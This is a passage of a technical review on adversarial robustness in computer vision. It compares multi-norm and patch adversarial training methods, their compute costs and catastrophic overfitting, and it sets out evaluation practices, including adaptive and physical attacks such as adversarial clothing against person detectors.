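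### Training across several norms

Later methods were designed to reduce the conflict or the computation. Multi steepest descent (MSD; Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) builds one perturbation instead of one per norm. At every step, it computes a move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. E-AT (Croce and Hein, 2022) fine-tunes a model that is already robust to one norm. It uses one attack per batch, more often the one the model is less robust to. RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adds a loss term that makes the model's class scores similar under attacks in different norms.

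*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights, estimated from its internal activations. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The smaller budgets in the table are 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The larger ones are 8/255, 1.5 and 12, respectively. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training | Smaller budgets: clean | Smaller budgets: union | Larger budgets: clean | Larger budgets: union |
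|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 87.2 | 55.4 | 83.5 | 25.5 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 85.6 | 56.4 | 74.6 | 35.6 |
| RAMP | 86.3 | 59.1 | 74.4 | 37.1 |
| RAMP with S²O | 87.1 | 59.9 | 74.9 | 37.5 |

The gains from S²O are less than a point, and the choice of budgets matters far more. In every row, union accuracy is within 0.1 points of the accuracy under the hardest single attack. Nearly every image classified correctly under that attack was also classified correctly under the other two, so improving accuracy under the hardest attack was almost the only way to raise union accuracy.

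*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses three copies of the same network. One trains on ℓ∞ attacks, another trains on ℓ2 attacks, and the third holds a running average of their weights. Late in training, the first two periodically restart from that average. Only the averaged network is kept at the end, so the final model is no larger than an ordinary one. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, in percent.

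| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 128/255 | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective | 85.61 | 39.48 | 61.34 | 50.41 |
| MSD | 82.91 | 46.08 | 58.97 | 52.53 |
| RAMP | 82.00 | 48.32 | 55.57 | 51.95 |
| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 86.94 | 46.24 | 65.09 | 55.67 |

*Generalist++* labels the last column "union", but it is a mean and can't be compared with the union accuracies in *S2O*. Generalist's true union accuracy is at most 46.24%, while RAMP's could be as high as 48.32%, so their order might reverse on union accuracy, which is the measure that matters when an attacker can choose between the attacks. With a larger network, Generalist was more accurate than RAMP under both attacks (53.29% vs. 50.00% and 68.07% vs. 58.92%). On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Generalist improved on ordinary adversarial training by only 1 to 2 points.

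All of these budgets are far too small to include patches. An ℓ1 limit of 12 lets the attacker turn four black pixels of a colour image white, while an 8×8 patch can repaint 64 pixels. The results show what joint training can do within these budgets, but not how well it would work for patches.

### One network for a range of attack strengths

A model trained at one ℓ∞ limit also does worse at others. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026), Hou and Liu give the network the limit ε as a second input. A small added module uses ε to rescale the network's internal features, and training draws a different ε each time. They call the result a threat conditional network (TCN). The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, for a ResNet-18 under 20 steps of PGD.

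| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| Random ε, ordinary network | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 |
| TCN, given the true ε | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |
| TCN, always given 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |

The third row is for a defender who knows how strong the attack on each image is. Real defenders seldom know this, so the last row is the fairer test. TCN still beat the model trained at 8/255 at every strength in that row. The method worked less well with a larger network on Tiny ImageNet, where TCN scored 21.82% at 8/255 even when given the true ε, compared with 39.61% for the model trained at that limit.

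### Choosing one of 21 attacks at each step

The average and max objectives become expensive as the number of attacks grows. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, treat the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only the result of that pick. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), fine-tunes a model that is already robust to one norm. Its 21 attacks are the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, one based on a model of human perception, and 17 visible distortions such as snow, fog, blur and JPEG compression. Each step works as follows:

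1. Reward each attack for how quickly the loss under it has fallen over its recent uses.
2. Add credit or blame for its apparent effect on the losses under other attacks.
3. Turn the reward into a score and add a bonus for attacks that training has rarely used.
4. Draw one attack at random, favouring high scores, and run it on the batch.
5. Update the weights, with 8/9 of the loss from the attacked images and 1/9 from the clean ones.

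In the second step, CAS divides the credit in proportion to how often training used each attack. Suppose the loss under blur falls from 2.0 to 1.6 between two uses of blur, and training used the ℓ∞ attack three times and snow once in between. The improvement is ln(2.0/1.6), or 0.22. The ℓ∞ attack gets three quarters of the credit, 0.17, and snow gets 0.06, even if snow caused the whole improvement. Many repetitions should average out some of these errors.

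To see how the attacks interact, Wang and colleagues started from an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model and fine-tuned it on one attack after another, for three epochs each. They measured robust accuracy before and after each stage and arranged the changes in a matrix, with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. The main patterns were:

- ℓ∞ training improved robustness to ℓ2 attacks, but ℓ2 training reduced robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.
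- Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most of the distortions, while training on most distortions reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks.
- Gabor noise, a pattern of fine stripes, helped against many other attacks, and JPEG compression did the most harm.
- The changes added up to a net loss.

The matrix doesn't separate true conflicts from forgetting. The model started robust to ℓ∞ attacks, so three epochs of training on almost anything else could weaken that robustness, even if training on both attacks together would have preserved it. The order of the stages may matter too.

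The table gives the final CIFAR-10 results in percent and the average fine-tuning time over three datasets. The overall mean gives the group of three norm-bounded attacks the same weight as the group of 18 other attacks.

| Method | Clean | Norm-bounded | Other attacks | Overall mean | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.90 | 31.13 | 35.88 | 33.51 | – |
| Random choice | 84.62 | 53.81 | 49.00 | 51.41 | 2,387 |
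| E-AT | 83.56 | 52.86 | 50.14 | 51.50 | 2,391 |
| All 21 attacks, averaged | 84.56 | 53.47 | 49.46 | 51.46 | 47,241 |
| CAS | 85.26 | 52.91 | 50.67 | 51.79 | 2,408 |

CAS beat random choice by 0.4 points overall, about as much as the results varied between runs. Its lead was larger on the house-number dataset SVHN, at 57.76% to 55.91%. More usefully, random choice did as well on CIFAR-10 as computing all 21 attacks at every step, and took a twentieth of the time. These are average accuracies, so union accuracy across the 21 attacks could be much lower.

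None of the 21 attacks is an optimised patch. CAS could include one without any change to the method, but its results don't show what effect that would have.

### Patches and ℓ∞ noise in one classifier

In the closest experiment, Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, trained a video classifier on ℓ∞ PGD attacks and on the adversarial rectangles of Wu and colleagues. Training on one kind of attack gave some protection against related attacks but usually not against the other kind. Training on both improved robustness across the two kinds but lowered clean accuracy.

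Lo and Patel attribute this loss to batch normalisation, which depends on statistics of the training data. Clean, noisy and patched videos have different statistics, so one set of values fits none of them well. Their method, MultiBN, therefore uses separate normalisation layers for clean videos, norm-bounded attacks and physical attacks, and shares all other weights. A small module estimates the type of input and weights the three sets of layers accordingly. They report better robustness and clean accuracy than with earlier joint training.

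This is encouraging, but the patch attack was fairly weak. To save computation, Lo and Patel put the rectangle at a random position in each frame instead of searching for a harmful one. Such a search made a large difference in Rao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. A video with both a patch and ℓ∞ noise also fits none of the three sets, so an attacker might use the combination to disrupt the selection module.

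For object detectors, PBCAT's gains from adding global noise to patches suggest that the two kinds of training can help each other, but its tests didn't include an ℓ∞ attack. What is missing is a direct comparison on still images, with these parts:

- one network and dataset, with separate models trained on clean images, ℓ∞ noise alone, patches alone, and both under each of the three joint objectives
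- the same number of weight updates for every model, and several random seeds
- strong ℓ∞ attacks and patches with a full position search, with results for each image so that the union accuracy is exact
- a combined attack that puts a patch and ℓ∞ noise on the same image

A joint model would aim to match two specialists, each trained against only one of the attacks. Matching both would show that the two kinds of robustness do not conflict at those budgets. Separate CIFAR-10 experiments reached 54.9% accuracy under 8×8 patches (Rao and colleagues) and 50.69% under ℓ∞ noise of 8/255 (Wong, Rice and Kolter), though with different networks and attacks. If a joint model had both of these accuracies, its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks, would be 50.69% if every image it failed on under patches also failed under noise, but only about 28% if the failures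 were independent.

Until someone runs this comparison, a defender who needs both kinds of robustness could start by choosing randomly between patches and ℓ∞ noise for each batch. This needs the least compute of the three objectives, and the CAS results don't suggest that it is much worse than computing every attack.

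## What the training costs and how to reduce it

Adversarial training on patches can take roughly 10 to 25 times as much computation as ordinary training, and almost all of the extra computation is used to generate the attacks. The main ways to reduce it are to take fewer attack steps, try fewer patch positions, or reuse computation from earlier steps. All of them can weaken the attack, and a model trained with a single attack step per image sometimes ends up with no robustness.

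### Counting the passes

The cost of a run is roughly the cost of the passes for one image, times the number of images, times the number of epochs. Passes differ in cost, so it helps to take one forward pass as the unit. Trying a position costs 1 unit, because it needs only the loss. A PGD step costs about 2, since it also needs a backward pass to the pixels. A weight update costs about 3, because its backward pass computes gradients for the weights as well. (An attack that computes the weight gradients too, only to discard them, also pays 3 units per step.)

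Rao and colleagues trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, or 10 million images in total, and attacked half of them with 25 PGD steps. In millions of units, that comes to:

| Training | Weight updates | PGD steps | Position trials | Total | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| Patches at random positions | 30 | 250 | 0 | 280 | 9 |
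| Local search, one direction | 30 | 250 | 125 | 405 | 14 |
| Local search, four directions | 30 | 250 | 500 | 780 | 26 |

DOA's exhaustive search takes 875 forward passes per face, but fine-tuning on 3,178 images for five epochs keeps the whole run to about 16 million units. Each unit takes far more computation than one on CIFAR-10 because the images have 49 times as many pixels.

These counts are only a guide to running time. On one V100 graphics card, Metzen and colleagues needed about 11 hours for ordinary training on Tiny ImageNet and about two days for meta adversarial training (MAT). Image-specific training with the same five gradient steps took an hour less than MAT, which is close to the 48 hours the count predicts. But the count also predicts that MAT's trials of stored patches would add about 18 hours, and they added only one. Timing a few hundred batches before a long run is therefore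 worthwhile.

If the training covers several kinds of attack, drawing one at random for each batch keeps the cost from growing with their number.

### More steps or a better position?

Rao and colleagues also compared their training methods at an equal budget of 50 forward passes per attack. Local search in four directions uses five forward passes per step, so the budget allowed only 10 steps, while training with patches at random positions allowed 50. The table shows accuracy in percent under the full-search attack. The compute per attack, in units, includes the backward passes.

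| Training patches | PGD steps | Cost per attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corner | 50 | 100 | 23.1 | 8.4 |
| Random position | 50 | 100 | 64.3 | 80.0 |
| Local search, one direction | 25 | 75 | 37.2 | 89.6 |
| Local search, four directions | 10 | 60 | 43.5 | 76.8 |

The budget is equal only in forward passes. When backward passes are also counted, random placement used two thirds more computation than the four-direction search, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. The CIFAR-10 result still holds when the four-direction search gets more computation. With 25 steps, it uses 150 units of computation per attack and reached 54.9%, well below the 64.3% from random positions at 100 units.

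On CIFAR-10, doubling the patch optimization steps from 25 to 50, with patches placed at random, raised accuracy from 36.7% to 64.3%. On the GTSRB traffic signs, the extra steps did not help (83.6% with 25 steps, 80.0% with 50), and a one-direction search over positions did better with less computation. This is probably because a CIFAR-10 patch can do harm almost anywhere, so its content matters most, while many of the allowed positions on GTSRB cover only background, where improving the content helps little.

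Attacking the undefended model with patches at a dozen fixed positions takes little compute and helps decide whether training should include a position search. If the patches succeed at nearly all positions, the training compute should go to PGD steps at random positions. If they succeed at only a few, some of it should go to a position search, leaving enough PGD steps to optimize the patch's content. Ten steps were apparently too few on GTSRB, where the four-direction search did slightly worse than random placement. These results come from single training runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

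### Several objects in one image

An object detector may need a patch on every object. *PBCAT* gives formulas for the number of passes each method would need per training iteration on an image with n objects. In these formulas, k is the number of PGD steps, t is the number of positions tried (per step for Rao and colleagues, in total for DOA), and p is the number of stored patches MAT tries before choosing one. The last column applies the formulas to an image with seven objects, using the methods' published classifier settings.

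| Method | Passes | Settings | Seven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | n·k·(1 + t) | k = 25, t = 4 | 875 |
| DOA, gradient-guided | n·(t + k) | t = 30, k = 50 | 560 |
| MAT | n·(p + 1) | p = 5 | 42 |
| PBCAT | 1 | – | 1 |

With DOA's exhaustive search (t = 875), the total would be 6,475.

The formula for MAT in *PBCAT* gives too few passes because it allows for only one gradient step on the chosen patch. MAT tries p patches, takes K gradient steps on the chosen one and then updates the weights. Metzen and colleagues count this as K + 1 forward-and-backward passes plus p forward passes. With p = 5 and K = 5, seven objects would need 7 × (5 + 5) = 70 passes for the patches and one for the weights, or 71 instead of 42. Metzen and colleagues' own traffic-light detector needed only four passes per update, however many lights the image contained, because they used three gradient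 steps, no trials and a single patch per image.

Multiplying everything by n also overestimates the number of passes. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, so PGD can optimise all seven patches at once. DOA would then need n·t + k passes, or 260 instead of 560. Testing one position per object in each pass and comparing the losses separately for each object would reduce this to about 80, though patches on neighbouring objects could affect each other's losses.

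### Free and single-step training

PBCAT needs only one pass because it uses free adversarial training, which computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation in the same backward pass. Free training repeats this r times on each batch and divides the number of epochs by r to keep the total computation about the same. PBCAT uses r = 8, so it goes through the data six times instead of 48. Taking eight full PGD steps before every update would require about six times as much computation.

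Eight steps per batch are just enough to take a pixel value in the patch from zero change to PBCAT's limit. However, the weights change after every step, so the patch is always slightly out of date. In PBCAT's pseudocode, the perturbation also carries over to the next batch, where it starts fitted to different images.

Single-step training takes one large attack step per image. It is known to fail through catastrophic overfitting, which can eliminate robustness to PGD within a few epochs (*SORA*, 2026). In one CIFAR-10 run in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), robustness collapsed after 19 epochs.

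A random start helps prevent the collapse, but it can fail at larger perturbation limits. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) proposed N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before the step and doesn't clip the result back to ε. They report that this prevents the collapse at large limits, although *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that the collapse still happens at even larger ones.

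*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods on the same networks. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results against ℓ∞ attacks, averaged over three runs. NuAT is a single-step method that also penalises the model for giving different outputs on nearby inputs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 |
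| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 |
| One step, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 |

Free training matched plain PGD's robustness in less than a third of the time, but its clean accuracy was 10 points lower. The second row is probably a fairer baseline, because Pan and Yao say they used weight averaging (keeping a running average of the weights) for all methods. Compared with that row, free training was 6 points less robust, while NuAT came within half a point in 42% of the time. Pan and Yao also kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which can hide a collapse later in training.

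### Does catastrophic overfitting happen with patches?

No published study seems to have tested whether adversarial training against patches works with a single attack step. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) provides the closest evidence, but it covers attacks on scattered pixels and leaves patches to future work. When the attacker could change any 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, a model trained with one attack step had 0.0% robust accuracy, compared with 36.2% for a model trained with 20 steps.

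The cause was that the model remained vulnerable at other pixels, which the one-step attack had failed to find. In the ℓ∞ case, by contrast, the model stays vulnerable to changes smaller than those in training. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by scaling the one-step changes down in stages, but accuracy never fell below 69%. N-FGSM's noise alone raised robust accuracy only to 0.3%.

Their remedy smooths the training loss by adding the loss on clean images and replacing the fixed labels with softer ones based on the model's own predictions. Together with the noise, this gave 63.0% robust accuracy after 50 minutes of training, compared with 65.5% after 5 hours and 22 minutes for a 20-step version.

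More steps don't always prevent the collapse. In a test with 40 pixels, 20-step training also failed unless the attack stopped as soon as the model misclassified the image. Stopping early can also save computation if the program drops misclassified images from the batch.

Patch training has a similar weakness, because a single step can't explore many positions. But the problem should be easier for patches, since an 8×8 patch has 625 possible positions on a 32×32 image, while there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels. MAT worked fairly well with one gradient step, but its stored patches had accumulated many earlier steps, so this is little evidence of how well one-step patches made from scratch would work. Zhong and Liu used 20 steps for their patch-trained models.

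Anyone who tries single-step patch training should run a stronger attack after every epoch. On CIFAR-10, running 20 PGD steps on 200 held-out images would add about 4% to the computation for an epoch in which half of the images carry one-step patches. If accuracy under this attack drops suddenly, they should return to the previous checkpoint and continue training with more attack steps.

### Training times for detectors

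Xiao Li and colleagues report these training times, in hours, on eight RTX 3090 graphics cards:

| Detector | ℓ∞ training | PBCAT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 34 | 44 | 29% |
| FCOS | 26 | 38 | 46% |
| DN-DETR | 32 | 48 | 50% |

The paper calls the increase in training time slight, which understates it for DN-DETR. Most of the increase comes from selecting sub-patches on the CPU, so moving that work to the GPUs should reduce it. The paper also describes the training time as comparable to that of standard training, but it gives no times for detectors trained without an attack.

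PBCAT still takes far less compute than the classifier methods would. With 25 PGD steps and a four-direction search, each update would take 153 units instead of 3, even if all the objects in an image shared the same passes. Training Faster R-CNN would then take about 72 days instead of 34 hours.

The times leave out the adversarial training of the backbone, which another group had already done. As a rough estimate, that training would take about 1 billion units on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, assuming three PGD steps per image and 90 epochs. Training the detector takes only 17 million units, but its images have roughly 20 times as many pixels, so the backbone would need about three times as much computation as the detector. Anyone who uses a ResNet-50 can download robust weights and skip the backbone training. A YOLO detector has no such weights, so training its backbone would probably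 take the largest share of the computation.

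## Testing a patch-trained model

A model trained on short attacks needs to be tested with a much longer one. On CIFAR-10, the classifier that Rao and colleagues trained on patches at random positions had 83.2% robust accuracy when the test attack ran for 50 steps, but 42.8% when it ran for 1,000. No attack, however long, can prove that a model is safe, but masking defences can provide such a proof for a single patch of limited size. On CIFAR-10, their proven accuracy is higher than the accuracy of a patch-trained classifier under attack with patches of the same size.

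### Accuracy under attack is an upper limit

A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but an attack can fail even when a harmful patch exists. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible patch.

Rao and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 classifiers with patches at random positions and varied the number of PGD steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, converted from their error rates. Every column except the last uses 3 restarts.

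| Training patches | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 100 steps, 30 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random content, random position | 45.3 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| PGD, fixed corner | 68.8 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 36.2 | 26.1 | 28.8 |
| PGD, random position | 83.6 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 42.8 | 67.0 |

The attack used 25 steps during training. For the model trained with PGD at random positions, going from 10 to 100 steps at test time lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, but by 1,000 steps accuracy had nearly halved. Doubling the number of steps once is therefore too weak a check. A tester should use at least 40 times the number of training steps, as Rao and colleagues did, before concluding that accuracy has stopped falling.

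The last two columns both allow 3,000 steps per image. Long runs did far more damage than many short runs to the model trained with PGD at random positions, but slightly less to the model trained on random content, so a good test includes both.

The tester should combine the runs image by image, and count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly in every run. Suppose three runs on four images each fool the model once, on a different image each time. Each run alone gives an accuracy of 75%, but an attacker who keeps the best patch for each image reduces it to 25%. Even if each run has only an independent 5% chance of success on an image, the chance that at least one of 33 runs succeeds is 82%.

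Rao and colleagues scored their models this way over 33 restarts, 3 with 1,000 steps and 30 with 100. Models trained with patches at random positions, with one-direction search and with full search had accuracies of 36.7%, 37.2% and 54.9%. Under a weaker full-search attack, with 50 steps and 3 restarts, the accuracies were 74.3%, 74.0% and 75.6%. With 1,000 test images, the margin of error is about 3 points, so only the longer test could show the advantage of full-search training.

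### A test procedure

The following order puts the cheap checks first.

| Step | What to run | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean accuracy | Ordinary test images | Training that costs too much accuracy without an attack |
| 2. Harmless patches | Grey, white and random-noise patches | Errors that come from hiding part of the object |
| 3. More steps | At least 40 times the training number | Robustness only to short attacks |
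| 4. More restarts | 30 or more, with the worst result for each image | Weak spots that the attack reaches from only a few starting points |
| 5. Position search | All positions a real attacker could use, including any that training left out | Robustness only at the training positions |
| 6. Several initialisations | Noise, plain grey, image crops, and patches made on other models | Robustness only to patches like those in training |
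| 7. Larger sizes and new shapes | Patches with 1.5 and 2 times the area, strips, circles, several pieces | Overfitting to the training rectangle |
| 8. Adaptive attack | An attack on the complete system, including any filters | A defence that works only while the attacker ignores it |
| 9. Black-box attack | Random search on the model's outputs | Gradients that mislead the attacker |

To save computing time, the tester can stop attacking an image once any attack on it has fooled the model. Larger patches are a different threat, so they should be scored separately.

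The second step needs plain patches in more than one colour. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared optimised patches with plain ones on MS-COCO photographs. The mean average precision of a YOLOv5 detector was 58.9 with grey patches, 53.8 with white ones and 23.6 with their optimised patch. With an earlier patch designed to look natural, it was 42.7, only 11 points below plain white. A tester who compared that patch only with unpatched photographs would attribute the whole drop in precision to the attack, although a plain white patch causes part of it.

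A patch's starting content can also decide the result. The models that Metzen and colleagues trained with universal adversarial training looked fairly robust until the attack started from image crops. New patch shapes need their own tests because DOA's protection against eyeglass frames and face masks varied widely between networks.

Some faults appear only when the tester both enlarges the patch and adapts it to the defence. Feature norm clipping (FNC) is a defence that limits how large a detector's internal features can become. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Faster R-CNN in their 2025 study of adversarial clothes. At the usual patch size, the defended detector's average precision for people stayed above 53 under adaptive patches, which are optimised against the defence, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. Non-adaptive patches with sides 1.5 times as long still left the defended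 detector above 60. But patches that were both larger and adaptive removed all of its advantage over the undefended detector.

For a model that relies on adversarial training alone, PGD using the model's weights is already an adaptive attack. If the system also filters the image or removes suspected patches, an adaptive attack has to include that step in its computation. Zheng and colleagues found that defences with complex or random components were relatively robust to adaptive attacks. They also found that a defence's accuracy at locating patches was a poor guide to how well it protected the model, and that average precision on the attacked objects was a better one.

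### Random search when gradients mislead

Sparse-RS, the random search of Croce and colleagues, needs only the model's class scores. For patches it works as follows:

1. Put the patch at a random position and fill it with squares of random colours, with every colour channel at its minimum or maximum.
2. Propose one change, either a new position near the current one or a new colour for a small square inside the patch.
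3. Run the model and compute the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class.
4. Keep the change if the margin fell, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat until the margin is below zero, which means that the model's answer is wrong, or until the query limit runs out.

For example, if the margin is 1.7 and a new position gives 1.9, the patch stays where it is. If recolouring a square then lowers the margin to 1.2, the search keeps the new colour. The proposed moves and squares shrink as the search goes on, much as a gradient attack might reduce its step size.

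With 20×20 patches on ImageNet and up to 10,000 queries, this search fooled an ordinary ResNet on 79.5% of images and a VGG network on 87.8%. The median search needed fewer than 450 queries on either network. The white-box attack of Rao and colleagues reached 82.2% and 98.3%, respectively.

If random search does better than a white-box attack, gradient masking is the likely cause. Zhong and Liu found an extreme case among models trained against scattered-pixel attacks. A CIFAR-10 model trained on PGD₀, an older gradient attack, classified 61.1% of images correctly under that attack but only 4.9% under Sparse-RS, which uses random search.

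They also attacked their own patch-trained models in several ways. Their gradient attack, Sparse-PGD, has two versions. One updates only the content under the current patch, and the other also updates content at positions where the patch might move next. Accuracies are in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5×5 patch | ImageNet-100, 14×14 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Sparse-RS | 72.9 | 57.2 |
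| Sparse-PGD, current patch only | 56.0 | 41.2 |
| Sparse-PGD, other positions too | 73.3 | 71.2 |
| Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD, worst result per image | 55.9 | 39.6 |

On ImageNet-100, random search beat the gradient attack of Rao and colleagues by 16 points, a clear sign that the gradient attack was missing effective patches. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks agreed within 0.2 points, yet both overestimated robustness by at least 17 points. Agreement between a white-box and a black-box attack is therefore weak evidence that either has found the worst patches.

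Random search is also slow. In Zhong and Liu's tests on scattered pixels, it did poorly with fewer than 100 queries and was still improving at 10,000. A failed attack may therefore only mean that the search was too short, although any successful attack reveals a real weakness.

### AutoAttack and minimum-norm ensembles

Norm-bounded attacks have an established standard test. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all of them:

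- APGD with cross-entropy, a form of PGD that reduces its own step size when progress stalls.
- APGD with a loss based on ratios of differences between class scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this loss, so an overconfident model can't make its gradient vanish that way.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that leads to a wrong answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that changes square regions and uses no gradients.

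In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues object that AutoAttack tests only one limit ε at a time, doesn't show how close it came to the worst case, and doesn't let the tester choose how much computation to use. They instead use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, so one set of runs gives the accuracy at every ε. For example, if the smallest changes found on five images are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 14 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy is 80% at ε = 4, 40% at ε = 8 and zero at ε = 14.

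The shape of that curve matters because the ranking of models can change along it. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 limit, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking.

No single attack finds the smallest change that fools the model on every image, so researchers combined several attacks and kept the smallest such change for each image. They started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more forward and backward passes to the attack that improved the results most per extra pass. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

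At AutoAttack's usual perturbation limits, the 12,000-pass version was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models for ℓ2, 10 for ℓ1 and 5 for ℓ∞. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack remains a sensible default for the usual ℓ∞ test at 8/255, and the newer method is most useful for ℓ2 or when the size of the attack is uncertain. However, all the attacks in the newer method use gradients, so it can overestimate the robustness of a model with misleading gradients, while AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't need them.

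No test for patches is as well established, and Scionis and colleagues list patches only as a possible extension. The closest equivalent is Sparse-AutoAttack, Zhong and Liu's name for the combination in the last row of the table above. It runs each of its three attacks for up to 10,000 steps and can handle several patches or patches of any shape. Testing 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against changes to scattered pixels took about two and a half hours on one V100 graphics card. Sparse-AutoAttack is a good starting point for testing a classifier, but it doesn't cover universal patches or object detectors.

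Zheng and colleagues have published 94,000 images with 94 types of patch for testing detectors. A fixed collection makes results comparable, but a tester should follow a good score with an adaptive attack.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that an adaptive attack printed on a single shirt and pair of trousers had defeated nine defences on Faster R-CNN, including adversarial training.

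They designed the pattern on a 3D model of a person, which they rendered from different angles into photographs of real scenes. Each optimisation step changed the pattern to lower the detector's confidence, with a penalty for abrupt colour changes. Because clothes sit differently on different bodies, they optimised a pattern 10% larger than needed in each direction and used a randomly shifted crop of it at every step. They then printed the central crop on cloth and had it made into clothes.

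They made one set of clothes against three detectors at once: an undefended one, one trained on ℓ∞ noise with a limit of 4/255, and one with FNC. For comparison, they also made a set against each detector alone. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle four metres from the camera. The attack succeeded in a frame if the detector reported no person box that had a confidence above 0.5 and overlapped the person sufficiently. The table shows the success rate in percent, so lower is better for the defence.

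| Defence | Clothes made against the undefended detector | Clothes made against the ℓ∞-trained detector | Clothes made against all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| ℓ∞ training | 5.5 | 76.6 | 64.8 |
| IDBD (suppresses areas of high entropy) | 25.0 | 50.8 | 69.5 |
| UDF (adds a trained frame to the image) | 72.7 | 71.1 | 81.3 |
| LGS | 28.1 | 78.9 | 82.8 |
| Jedi | 78.9 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
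| APE (finds and clips unusual features) | 92.2 | 65.6 | 94.5 |
| SAC | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| FNC | 95.3 | 46.9 | 98.4 |

Adversarial training was the best of the nine defences against the shared set, but the clothes still hid the wearer in almost two thirds of the frames. The same detector would have looked nearly immune without an adaptive test, because non-adaptive attacks succeeded only 5.5% of the time, but clothes made specifically against it succeeded 76.6% of the time.

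All the rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests about 128 frames per test. Frames from the same video resemble one another, and only two people took part, so small differences between defences mean little. The main result doesn't depend on such differences, because the shared set succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence when the wearer faced the camera.

Most defences worked better at greater distances, but the adversarially trained detector did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this detector is worse at finding small objects in general. A physical test should therefore include people in ordinary clothes at every distance, for the same reason that a digital test includes grey patches.

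The detector had trained on faint noise and not on patches, so the study doesn't show how a patch-trained detector would do.

### What digital tests say about physical ones

The same study shows that digital tests can underestimate or overestimate how well a defence works physically. On rendered images, LGS had an average precision of only 0.9 against the clothes made for the undefended detector, but in the real videos, the detector with LGS found the wearer in about 72% of frames. Jedi had the best digital score of all the defences against the shared set, 17.2, but came fifth in the physical test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this digital score to unrealistic rendering.

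A digital attacker can usually set pixels more precisely than a printer and camera can reproduce them, so withstanding a strong digital attack is fairly good evidence that a model will also withstand printed patches of the same size and shape. A model that fails the digital test may still resist printed patches. The test is therefore better for finding faults in a model than for predicting how often a physical attack will succeed. It also doesn't cover larger objects or shapes that the tester left out.

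*AdvScene* (2026) tries to narrow this gap by reconstructing real scenes in 3D. It keeps the patch fixed and maps the viewpoints, distances and surroundings in which the attack succeeds. Testers can't vary these conditions freely in a collection of real photographs, and ordinary simulators don't reproduce a particular real place.

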